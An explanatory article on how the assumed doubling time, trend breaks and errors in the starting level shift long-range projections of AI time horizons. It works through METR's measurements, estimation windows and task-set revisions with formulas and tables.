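# How the assumed doubling time and the date of a trend break change long-range projections of AI capability

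## What a trend-line projection assumes

A trend-line projection estimates when a quantity will reach a given level by assuming that it will keep growing as it has in the past. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence work this way. Forecasters usually plot the quantity on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line, and extend the line until it reaches the level of interest. The projected date depends on the starting level and the doubling time. Many forecasters also assume that growth will speed up or slow down after a certain date. Modest changes to the doubling time or to the date of that change can shift the result by years.

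The measure that forecasters extrapolate most often is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced in March 2025. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR wanted a single scale that would cover many years of progress, and human working time can measure both a three-second question and an eight-hour project. A co-author of the method explains in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that ordinary benchmarks don't cover such a long period because their tasks tend to be about equally hard. Models fail most of the tasks at first and pass nearly all of them a few years later, after which the score carries little information.

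### From timed tasks to a single number

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on tasks that a program can score automatically. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out the method, gives examples. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, with the aim of making it thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

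When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times so that one slow worker does not dominate. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. When METR has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, the task set of January 2026, rely on such estimates. The share is much higher among long tasks. When it released the set, METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more.

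Next the AI model attempts every task several times, with software that lets it run commands and use tools, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to that decline, separately for each model, and a technical note by METR (2026) sets out the equation. In a slightly rearranged form it is

p = 1 / (1 + (L / h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, L is the task's length in human time, and β controls how steeply success falls off. The fitting procedure looks for the h and β that best match the model's record of passes and fails. At L = h the fraction L / h equals 1 and p equals one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for instance, is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which in the original paper came out four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

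Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and an 80% horizon one fifth as long, or 64 minutes. The curve then gives it a 20% chance of success on tasks of 1,600 minutes, or nearly 27 hours. The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the 50% horizon. Tasks of similar length also vary in how reliably a model completes them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is around its 50% horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

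That last figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements and answers to common questions. The time horizon is measured in the hours a human expert would need for a task, not the hours an AI can work unattended. A model that succeeds at a task typically finishes it several times faster than the expert. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

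The person whose working time defines the horizon is also new to the project, more like a freelance contractor than an established employee. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make repairs to METR's own code than the people who maintained it. A five-hour horizon therefore covers much less than five hours of an insider's work. How closely tidy, machine-scored tasks resemble real jobs is a separate question.

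### Steady doubling as a straight line

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of each leading model against the date on which its developer announced it. On a logarithmic axis the points lay close to a straight line, which corresponds to the formula

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the measured value from which the projection begins, t is the time since then, and D is the doubling time. The horizon has doubled when t equals D and quadrupled when t equals 2D. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D, the equation of a line with slope 1/D, so a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the step from 5 to 10 minutes takes up as much height as the step from 5 to 10 hours, because both are doublings.

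To get a date from the formula, a forecaster calculates the number of doublings remaining, N = log₂(target / H₀), and multiplies it by the doubling time, D, to get the wait.

The trend line describes past growth without explaining it, so it can't show when that growth will stop. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons are estimated without release dates, so exponential growth is a finding and not a product of the method. METR favors an exponential because it fitted the models of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which climbs to infinity at a finite date. METR also set aside the S-shaped logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. Assuming a constant doubling time D also rules out superexponential growth,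 in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

A straight-line projection also assumes that every doubling is an equal step, which is probably false on this measure. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. TH1.1 cannot show whether doublings are equal for long tasks, because none of its tasks exceeds 30 hours. METR has since updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

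### From 320 minutes to a month and a year

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Stronger models have followed, but this estimate is well below 16 hours, the level above which METR warns that measurements on the TH1.1 task set are unreliable.

Forecasters extrapolate the time horizon because its units have a meaning outside the test. They can extend the trend in past models to task lengths that would matter for the economy or for safety. METR chose one working month, 167 hours, to represent an AI that could write large applications or make new scientific discoveries, and could learn the context of a job as a new employee does in the first weeks.

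The one-month target is 10,020 minutes, which is 31.3 times the starting level, so N = log₂ 31.3 = 4.97. Five full doublings take the horizon from 5.3 hours to 10.7, 21.3, 42.7, 85.3 and 170.7 hours, slightly past the target. A working year of 2,000 hours is 375 times the starting level, or 8.55 doublings away. Going from the month to the year therefore takes 3.58 doublings, fewer than the 4.97 needed to reach the month, even though it adds about eleven times as many hours.

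With a doubling time of six months, chosen for easy arithmetic, the projected horizon reaches one month after 29.8 months, in May 2028, and one year after 51.3 months, in March 2030. METR's January 2026 estimates of the actual doubling time ranged from 89 to 196 days, depending largely on the estimation window, which is the range of release dates for the models included in the fit.

The starting level is also uncertain, but an error in it changes the number of doublings needed by the same amount for every target. If the true value is half the measured one, the projection needs one more doubling, whether the target is a month or a year. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Claude Opus 4.5, N for the one-month target would rise from 4.97 to 5.29.

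Larger errors are possible. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. Such errors affect the trend less, because models share them. If the tasks are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the whole line moves up but keeps the same slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single model's horizon.

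### Breaks, jumps and noise

So far D has stayed constant. A forecaster who expects it to change adds a break date, B: the time, counted from the starting point, at which growth passes from one doubling time, D₁, to another, D₂. Up to B the original formula holds with D₁. After B it becomes

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(B/D₁ + (t − B)/D₂)

The exponent is the number of doublings before the break plus the number since. On the chart, the line bends at B without a gap. Growth may speed up or slow down at a break. A reversion is a break after which growth returns to an earlier, slower rate. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicts a reversion in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on computation.

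A one-time jump in level differs from a change in growth rate, though the two can look the same for a while. Suppose a new training method doubles the horizon overnight and growth then continues at its old pace. With a six-month doubling time, every later milestone arrives six months early, whether it is a month-long horizon or a year-long one. If growth speeds up instead, the time gained is larger for more distant milestones.

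Noise is the scatter of individual measurements around the line, and it changes neither the line's level nor its slope. The scatter is wide for time horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, a line from 320 minutes with a six-month doubling time predicts about seven hours, but METR measured twelve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for an upper limit. Seven hours lies inside that interval, so the model may have been exactly on the line. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

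Later models can show whether a single high point was noise, a jump or a break. Their results return to around the old line if the point was noise, stay a constant distance above it after a jump, and move steadily further above it after a break. People disagree even with more data. In November 2026 METR reported on progress inside Anthropic, using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score and does not measure a time horizon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

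That is a trend break at a specific date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the public models alone could instead show a single step up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the same chart several ways and settled on an intermediate reading, with a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If that is right, some of the past year's gain was a one-time jump, and a projection should count it once and base the doubling time only on the steeper slope.

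## How an error in the doubling time grows with distance

As long as growth stays steady, the wait for a target, T, is the number of doublings to go multiplied by the doubling time:

T = N · D

If a target is N doublings away and each doubling takes D months, the trend reaches it in T = N × D months, where N is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the starting horizon, H₀. Each extra month of doubling time therefore delays the target by N months. From Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, a horizon of one working month is 4.97 doublings away and one working year is 8.55. If the doubling time is a month longer than assumed, the trend reaches the one-month horizon about five months later than projected and the one-year horizon about eight and a half months later.

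A one-month difference in the assumed doubling time can move a forecast by half a year. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI forecasts that AI will handle month-long tasks in 2028, assuming that the task horizon doubles every six or seven months. The article puts GPT-5's horizon at around three hours and counts a month as four 40-hour weeks, which leaves 5.7 doublings. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, a six-month doubling time gives June 2028 and a seven-month one gives December 2028.

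The formula also assumes that every doubling counts equally. The difficulty curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. The assumption is therefore safer for a projection that starts at 320 minutes, at least up to the length of the longest tasks METR had.

### The same error, measured as a date and as a level

If the doubling time D is 10% too long, the wait T is also 10% too long, whether the target is near or far. The error in months is larger for distant targets only because their waits are longer. With a six-month doubling time, a 10% error shifts the projected date of the one-month horizon by three months and that of the one-year horizon by five.

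A forecast of the level on a fixed date behaves differently, because D is in the exponent of H₀ · 2^(t/D). If the true doubling time is six months, the horizon doubles ten times in five years, growing by a factor of 1,024. A forecaster who assumes 5.4 months, which is 10% too short, gets 11.1 doublings and a factor of about 2,200, so the projected level is 2.2 times the true level. Assuming 6.6 months, which is 10% too long, gives 9.1 doublings and a projected level that is 53% of the true one.

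More generally, if the assumed doubling time is too short by a fraction e, a period with n real doublings gets n / (1 − e) of them in the projection. The level is then too high by a factor of

2^(n · e / (1 − e))

For e = 10%, the exponent is n/9, so the projection adds one spurious doubling for every nine real ones. It is too high by 8% after one real doubling, by 47% after five, and by a factor of 4.7 after twenty.

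The gap between the two lines is a difference in dates when measured horizontally and a difference in levels when measured vertically. In the five-year example, the steeper line reaches 1,024 times the starting level after 54 months instead of 60. The horizontal gap is six months in five years, which seems tolerable. The vertical gap at 60 months is more than a factor of two, because the steeper line keeps growing during those six months. A forecast worded as "a month-long horizon by mid-2028" can therefore look quite accurate, while the same forecast worded as the horizon on a given day misses badly.

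### One starting point, three doubling times

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times, fitted to models released since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024. The table extends each trend from the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | Wait for one working month | Wait for one working year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 2.7 years (July 2028) | 4.6 years (July 2030) | 19 hours | 70 hours |
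| 130.8 days | 1.8 years (September 2027) | 3.1 years (December 2028) | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 88.6 days | 1.2 years (February 2027) | 2.1 years (December 2027) | 93 hours | 1,610 hours |

The slowest trend takes 2.2 times as long as the fastest to reach either target, a difference of nearly 18 months for a horizon of one working month and 30 months for one working year. All three trends start from the same measurement of the same model, yet the fastest reaches a horizon of one working year seven months before the slowest reaches one working month.

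The levels separate much faster. The highest is 4.8 times the lowest after one year and 23 times the lowest after two, and it would be 110 times the lowest after three. By then, the slowest of the three projections would have reached only a little over an eighth of a one-year horizon, while the fastest would have passed the one-year horizon about a year earlier.

All three projected levels for November 2026 lie above 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable measurement on the TH1.1 tasks. A forecaster who waited a year therefore could not have used the task set that produced the three doubling times to see which projection was right. Doing so requires longer tasks, like those that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026.

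### What an error in the starting level costs

An error in H₀ works differently. If the true starting level is the measured one divided by k, the number of doublings to go becomes

log₂(k · target / H₀) = N + log₂ k

and the arrival date moves by D · log₂ k. The target has dropped out of the expression, which is why its distance makes no difference to the delay. The projected level is also wrong by the same factor on every date. An overestimate by a factor of two today is still an overestimate by a factor of two in ten years.

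Kwa and colleagues illustrate the contrast in an appendix to their paper. They start from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and assume a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month is then eight doublings away, and the trend reaches it 4.8 years after o1's release. Making the doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, while halving o1's horizon would add only one doubling, or 0.6 years.

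Doubling D delays the projected date by N · D, while halving H₀ delays it by one D, so the ratio between the two delays is N, which is eight here. For a target only two doublings away, the ratio would be two.

The announcement that accompanied the paper, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), makes the point with a larger error. Even if the absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, arrival times would change by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. The announcement was less precise about the slope, which it put at around one to four doublings a year. At those rates, o1's eight doublings would take between two and eight years. That six-year spread is about three times the change caused by a tenfold error in the measurements.

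Errors of the size METR has found in practice have a smaller effect. The curve-fitting mistake changed horizon estimates by up to 20%, and in a March 2026 note METR listed other reasons a horizon may be wrong. Leaving out the public tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The overall choice of tasks often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. The next table converts these errors, and the tenfold one, into delays.

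| True starting level, compared with the measured one | Extra doublings | Delay at 196.5 days | Delay at 130.8 days | Delay at 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 0.32 | 2.1 months | 1.4 months | 0.9 months |
| 40% lower | 0.74 | 4.8 months | 3.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Half | 1.00 | 6.5 months | 4.3 months | 2.9 months |
| One tenth | 3.32 | 21.4 months | 14.3 months | 9.7 months |

An error in the starting level matters less when the trend is faster. On the fastest trend, growth makes up for a tenfold overestimate of that level in under ten months.

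All of this holds only if the error does not change the doubling time, as when every model's horizon is wrong by the same factor. The curve-fitting mistake did change it, because it inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones and so made the trend too steep. A rough estimate of the effect comes from comparing the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings higher. If the correction cut the newer model's horizon by the full 20% and left the older one's unchanged, the gap would shrink by 0.32 of a doubling and the average doubling time between them would rise by about 5%. With an initial doubling time of 130.8 days, that rise would add two months to the wait for a horizon of one working year, compared with only six weeks from the lower starting level.

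A mistake in the lengths of long tasks, most of which are estimates, could have a similar effect. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reports a warning from its researcher Tom Cunningham that if the estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR may be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Long tasks mostly affect the horizons of recent models, so an error in their lengths changes the slope of the trend line as well as its height.

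### When the starting level matters more

The same note calls the slope of the long-run trend, and the one-month date that follows from it, the most important numbers to estimate, ahead of the exact horizon of any model. For distant targets, the arithmetic supports this. But the paper's eight-to-one comparison is between a twofold error in the doubling time and a twofold error in the level, and the first is less likely. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, or roughly 19% either way. According to METR, the error bars on a single model's horizon have usually been about a factor of two each way.

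With errors of those sizes, the slope still matters more than the level, but by much less. Over o1's eight doublings, a 19% error in the doubling time adds up to a delay of about one and a half doublings, while a factor-of-two error in the level equals one doubling.

For any other case, compare the two shifts in the arrival date. An error of ΔD in the doubling time moves it by N · ΔD, and an error of a factor k in the level moves it by D · log₂ k. The starting level therefore matters more when

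log₂ k > N · (ΔD / D)

The break-even distance, in doublings, is log₂ k divided by the percentage error in the doubling time. The level is the larger source of error for targets nearer than this, and the doubling time is the larger source for targets farther away.

For the working month, the running example is close to the break-even point, where errors in the doubling time and the starting level shift the arrival date by about the same amount. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days around its doubling-time estimate of 130.8 days, and one of 170 to 729 minutes around its estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A doubling time of 161 days would delay arrival by 150 days, and a starting level of 170 minutes would delay it by 119. A doubling time of 107 days would bring arrival forward by 118 days, and a starting level of 729 minutes would bring it forward by 155. For the working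 year, the doubling time is the larger source of error. It could make arrival 258 days later or 204 days earlier, while the shifts from the starting level stay at 119 and 155 days.

The comparison therefore depends on how much error is allowed in the doubling time, and too small an allowance can reverse the rule. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error in the doubling time takes 12 doublings to match the possible error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons. Starting from 320 minutes, 12 doublings lead to a horizon of about 11 working years, and for any shorter target the starting level would be the bigger concern. But the 10% covers only different treatments of the human timings, not the choice of estimation window. Replacing the estimate of 130.8 days with 196.5 lengthens the doubling time by 50%. With an error that large, a factor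 of 2.3 in the starting level matters more only for targets within two and a half doublings.

The rule that the slope matters most holds less well for Claude Opus 4.6, which measured 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66. A target of one 40-hour working week is 1.74 doublings away, which takes 227 days at 130.8 days per doubling. Across METR's three doubling times, the wait ranges from 154 to 341 days. If the doubling time stays at 130.8 days but the true starting level was 5 hours, the wait is 392 days. If the true level was 66 hours, the model could already do week-long tasks on the day of its release. The uncertainty about this one measurement therefore matters more here than the full disagreement about the doubling time. A forecaster with this target would learn more from better tests of the current model than from a better estimate of the trend.

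### Chance deviations along the way

Even if the starting level and doubling time were exactly right, actual progress would deviate from the projected line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied this for 53 technologies, many with exponentially falling costs. They used a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each period by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so they accumulate. In a regression on time, such as METR's fit, each deviation is independent and the next value tends to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate than the regression on average, especially for short forecasts.

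Their model also shows how forecast error grows. Suppose a forecaster estimates the growth rate as the average change over the past m periods, then projects τ periods ahead from the latest value. If each shock has variance K², the variance of the forecast error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which recurs in every period of the forecast. The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record. The error in the growth rate accounts for a fifth of the variance when τ = m/4 and two thirds when τ = 2m.

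The formula is only a rough guide to time horizons, because models are released at irregular intervals and METR estimates growth in a different way. It suggests that error in the estimated growth rate outweighs future shocks once a projection is longer than the record behind it. The 130.8-day estimate rests on about 32 months of releases, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The working month is 21 months ahead, so future shocks would account for more of the error. The working year is 37 months ahead, slightly longer than the record, so the estimated growth rate would account for more. The 88.6-day estimate rests on less than two years of releases, and it puts the working year 25 months ahead, also longer than its record. The 196.5-day estimate rests on almost seven years of releases, which is longer than its projected wait of 4.6 years.

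## How well the doubling time is known

Published doubling times for the 50% time horizon range from 89 to 207 days, which is wider than the confidence interval around any one of them. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods, and much of the remaining difference comes from changes to METR's tasks.

### Fitting the slope

METR estimates the doubling time in two stages, which Moss (2026) sets out in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The first stage fits a success curve to each model separately and reads off its horizon. The second is an ordinary least-squares regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the release date:

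log₂ hᵢ = a + b · tᵢ + error

Here hᵢ is the horizon of model i, tᵢ is its release date, and b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is D = 1/b. Least squares chooses the line that minimizes the squared vertical distances to the points. With t̄ for the average release date, its slope is

b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄) · log₂ hᵢ / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

Each model's horizon affects the slope of the trend in proportion to how far the model's release date lies from the average. The oldest and newest models therefore affect it most, and models from the middle of the period hardly affect it, whatever their scores.

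The trend includes only frontier models. Of the 14 models that METR measured on TH1.1, 11 counted as state of the art. METR warns against treating its measurements as a complete record of the most capable models, and in 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon measurement.

METR calculates the interval around the doubling time with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates the effect of having drawn different tasks. The roughly 230 tasks of TH1.1 belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. The procedure samples families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then resamples the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It samples whole families because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Each new sample yields new horizons and a new trend line, and the spread of the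 resulting doubling times gives the interval.

The interval therefore shows how much the doubling time would vary with another set of similar tasks if the models, the estimation window, the recorded human times and the shape of the trend stayed the same. Moss fitted four trend shapes to the TH1.1 data and found that they match the past about equally well but give very different projections, so a narrow interval around D is not evidence that D is constant.

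### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In the current version of their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. This is about 1.8 doublings a year, with a range of 1.5 to 2.2. When METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, it fitted the trend on both the old and the new tasks.

| Task set | Models released since | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
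| TH1 | 2019 | 195.8 days | 162–223 |
| TH1.1, with TH1 values for the oldest models | 2019 | 196.5 days | not given |
| TH1 | 2023 | 165.3 days | 129–211 |
| TH1.1 | 2023 | 130.8 days | 107–161 |
| TH1 | 2024 | 108.9 days | not given |
| TH1.1 | 2024 | 88.6 days | not given |

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues give the most recent estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months (110 days). They used TH2, a new task set with much longer tasks.

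The November estimate of 110 days is within January's interval for models released since 2023, though near its lower end, and is about three weeks longer than January's estimate for models released since 2024. By itself, it therefore does not show that growth sped up during 2026. The exponential trend describes only tasks whose results a program can check. The update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

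### Choosing the estimation window

A long estimation window gives a more precise slope, and a short one gives a more current slope. If n models are evenly spaced over a window of length W and scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is approximately

σ · √(12/n) / W

Halving the window's length, W, also halves the number of models in it, n. The shorter length doubles the standard error and the smaller number of models multiplies it by √2, so together they make it about 2.8 times larger. A forecaster who kept only the second half of the window would need eight times as many models in that half to recover the lost precision.

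Only three of METR's models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, date from before 2023. Leaving them out removes about 60% of the time span and widens the interval for the slope on TH1 from 0.6 to 1.1 doublings a year.

Some of the agreement between TH1 and TH1.1 over the whole period also comes from the same three models. METR never retested them on the new tasks, partly because that would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It carried over their TH1 horizons, so the two long trend lines share their earliest points. The lines' doubling times differ by less than a day, but this is weaker confirmation than two separate sets of measurements would give. METR also notes that the newer points fit a straight line slightly less well.

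The long window has a different weakness. If the pace changes partway through, the fitted slope averages the two rates. Suppose the horizon doubles every eight months for two years and every four months for the next two. With evenly spaced models, the regression gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, which would be a third too long if the later pace continued.

When the window is short, the estimated doubling time can depend heavily on the exact start date. On TH1.1, METR measured a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. A line from the March version to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days, while a line from the November version gives 116 days because it leaves out eight months in which the horizon barely grew. A regression on all the models reduces this effect, but the early points still strongly affect the estimate.

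The newest model affects the fitted doubling time just as much, and its horizon is usually the least certain. Suppose twelve models are evenly spaced over 35 months and their measured horizons exactly fit a 131-day doubling time. The last has a measured horizon of 12 hours, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but its true horizon is five hours, the lower end of the interval that Lee discusses. Correcting that one value lengthens the fitted doubling time to 140 days. If the fit used only the last six models, the same correction would lengthen it to 173 days.

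Of METR's figures, the 88.6-day estimate is the most sensitive to a few unusual results, and its missing interval matters most. Trying several start dates and keeping the one with the steepest line also risks overstating the pace, because chance variation probably made that line steeper. But chance in the choice of tasks is a poor explanation for the whole difference between the long and short windows, since the interval for models released since 2023 ends at 161 days, well below the 196.5 days for the whole period. Whether the pace changed at a particular date, and why, is a separate question.

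### Errors that cancel and errors that tilt the line

An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. For example, the contractors' unfamiliarity with a project leaves the doubling time unchanged if it lengthens all tasks in the same proportion. The choice of success rate also has little effect, because METR finds very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons.

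Errors that grow with task length do change the slope. Suppose the measured horizon h′ is related to the true horizon h by

h′ = c · h^g

If a task of true length h is measured as h′ = c · h^g, then log₂ h′ = log₂ c + g · log₂ h. The constant c doesn't affect the slope of the trend, but g multiplies the slope, so a true doubling time of D is measured as D/g. If g = 1.1 and one-minute tasks are measured correctly, a 17-hour task appears twice as long as it is, and a true doubling time of 144 days appears as 131 days.

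Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and again found exponential progress, but with a shorter doubling time. They attribute the difference to the benchmark's time estimates, which understate the time needed for easier tasks more than for harder ones. Weaker models solve mainly easy tasks, so their horizons come out too short and the fitted trend is too steep.

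An error can also change the slope of the trend line if it affects models from some years more than others. METR checked for such an error in January 2026, when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. But on the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, and the horizons of the two other models METR tested in both systems also differed little. METR concluded that the software accounted for only a small part of the difference between TH1 and TH1.1.

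### How new tasks shortened the doubling time

Most of that difference came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The removed and revised tasks mostly had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell 21%, from 165 days to 131, which means 26% more doublings a year.

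The trend line became steeper because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, and the estimate for the November version fell by 57%. GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The gap between the March version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5, and about four fifths of that increase came from the lower estimate for GPT-4. Revising the estimate for a 2023 model can therefore change a projection for 2028, even if the estimate for the newest model hardly changes.

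The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this offers limited reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while about two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1. With so much overlap, chance alone should have moved the estimate less. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It regards the new set as better overall, but says it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

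The larger set, TH1.1, also relies more on guesses about how long the longest tasks take. METR had human times for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, and for five of the 31 in TH1.1. The extra tasks narrowed the intervals for recent models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. These intervals account for the sampling of tasks but not for errors in task lengths.

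### The regularization mistake and other curve choices

The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 came from regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values. It penalized steep curves, so every curve came out flatter than the data alone would have made it. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. Horizons for weak models tended to come out too short.

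The January estimates all predate the correction, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%. If the correction lengthens the doubling time by about 5%, as the rough comparison of GPT-4 with Claude Opus 4.5 suggests, the 130.8-day estimate becomes 137 days, which is well within the estimate's interval.

METR also examined other analysis choices, including the standard curve, which assumes that a strong model almost never fails very short tasks. Real models occasionally do, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve flatter. To measure this effect, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

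The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the alternative curves that METR considered reasonable. Other models generally varied less, because their horizons are further from the longest tasks in the set. Most of the alternatives lowered recent horizons, which would make the trend shallower. A version of the standard curve that gives all models the same steepness best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

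### Errors in the human times

Measurements of task length are uncertain. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Expert estimates are slightly less accurate, with 80% within a factor of four.

The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high, so errors in the recorded times do not simply average out. Because these tasks help determine the horizons of the strongest models, METR expects recent 50% horizons to be overestimates. In one test, METR capped every task length at eight hours. This reduced recent horizons by 10–15% and affected older models less.

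METR also tried SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added more and more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons with no error. This suggested that removing the error would cut frontier horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

The next table shows how reductions of this size would change the average doubling time between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons are about 7.7 doublings apart. It assumes that GPT-4's horizon stays the same.

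| Change in the analysis | Cut in the newest model's horizon | Lost doublings | Increase in doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task lengths capped at eight hours | 15% | 0.23 | 3% |
| Lowest reasonable alternative curve | 35% | 0.62 | 9% |
| SIMEX, central estimate | 30% | 0.51 | 7% |
| SIMEX, largest reduction not ruled out | 60% | 1.32 | 21% |

These increases come from a line through two models. In a regression on eleven evenly spaced models, changing only the last one would have a little under half as much effect. But the same error probably affects several recent models, which would bring the effect closer to the values in the table. The changes are smaller than the uncertainty METR already reports, which runs from 18% below its 130.8-day estimate to 23% above it, except for the most extreme SIMEX result, which is comparable.

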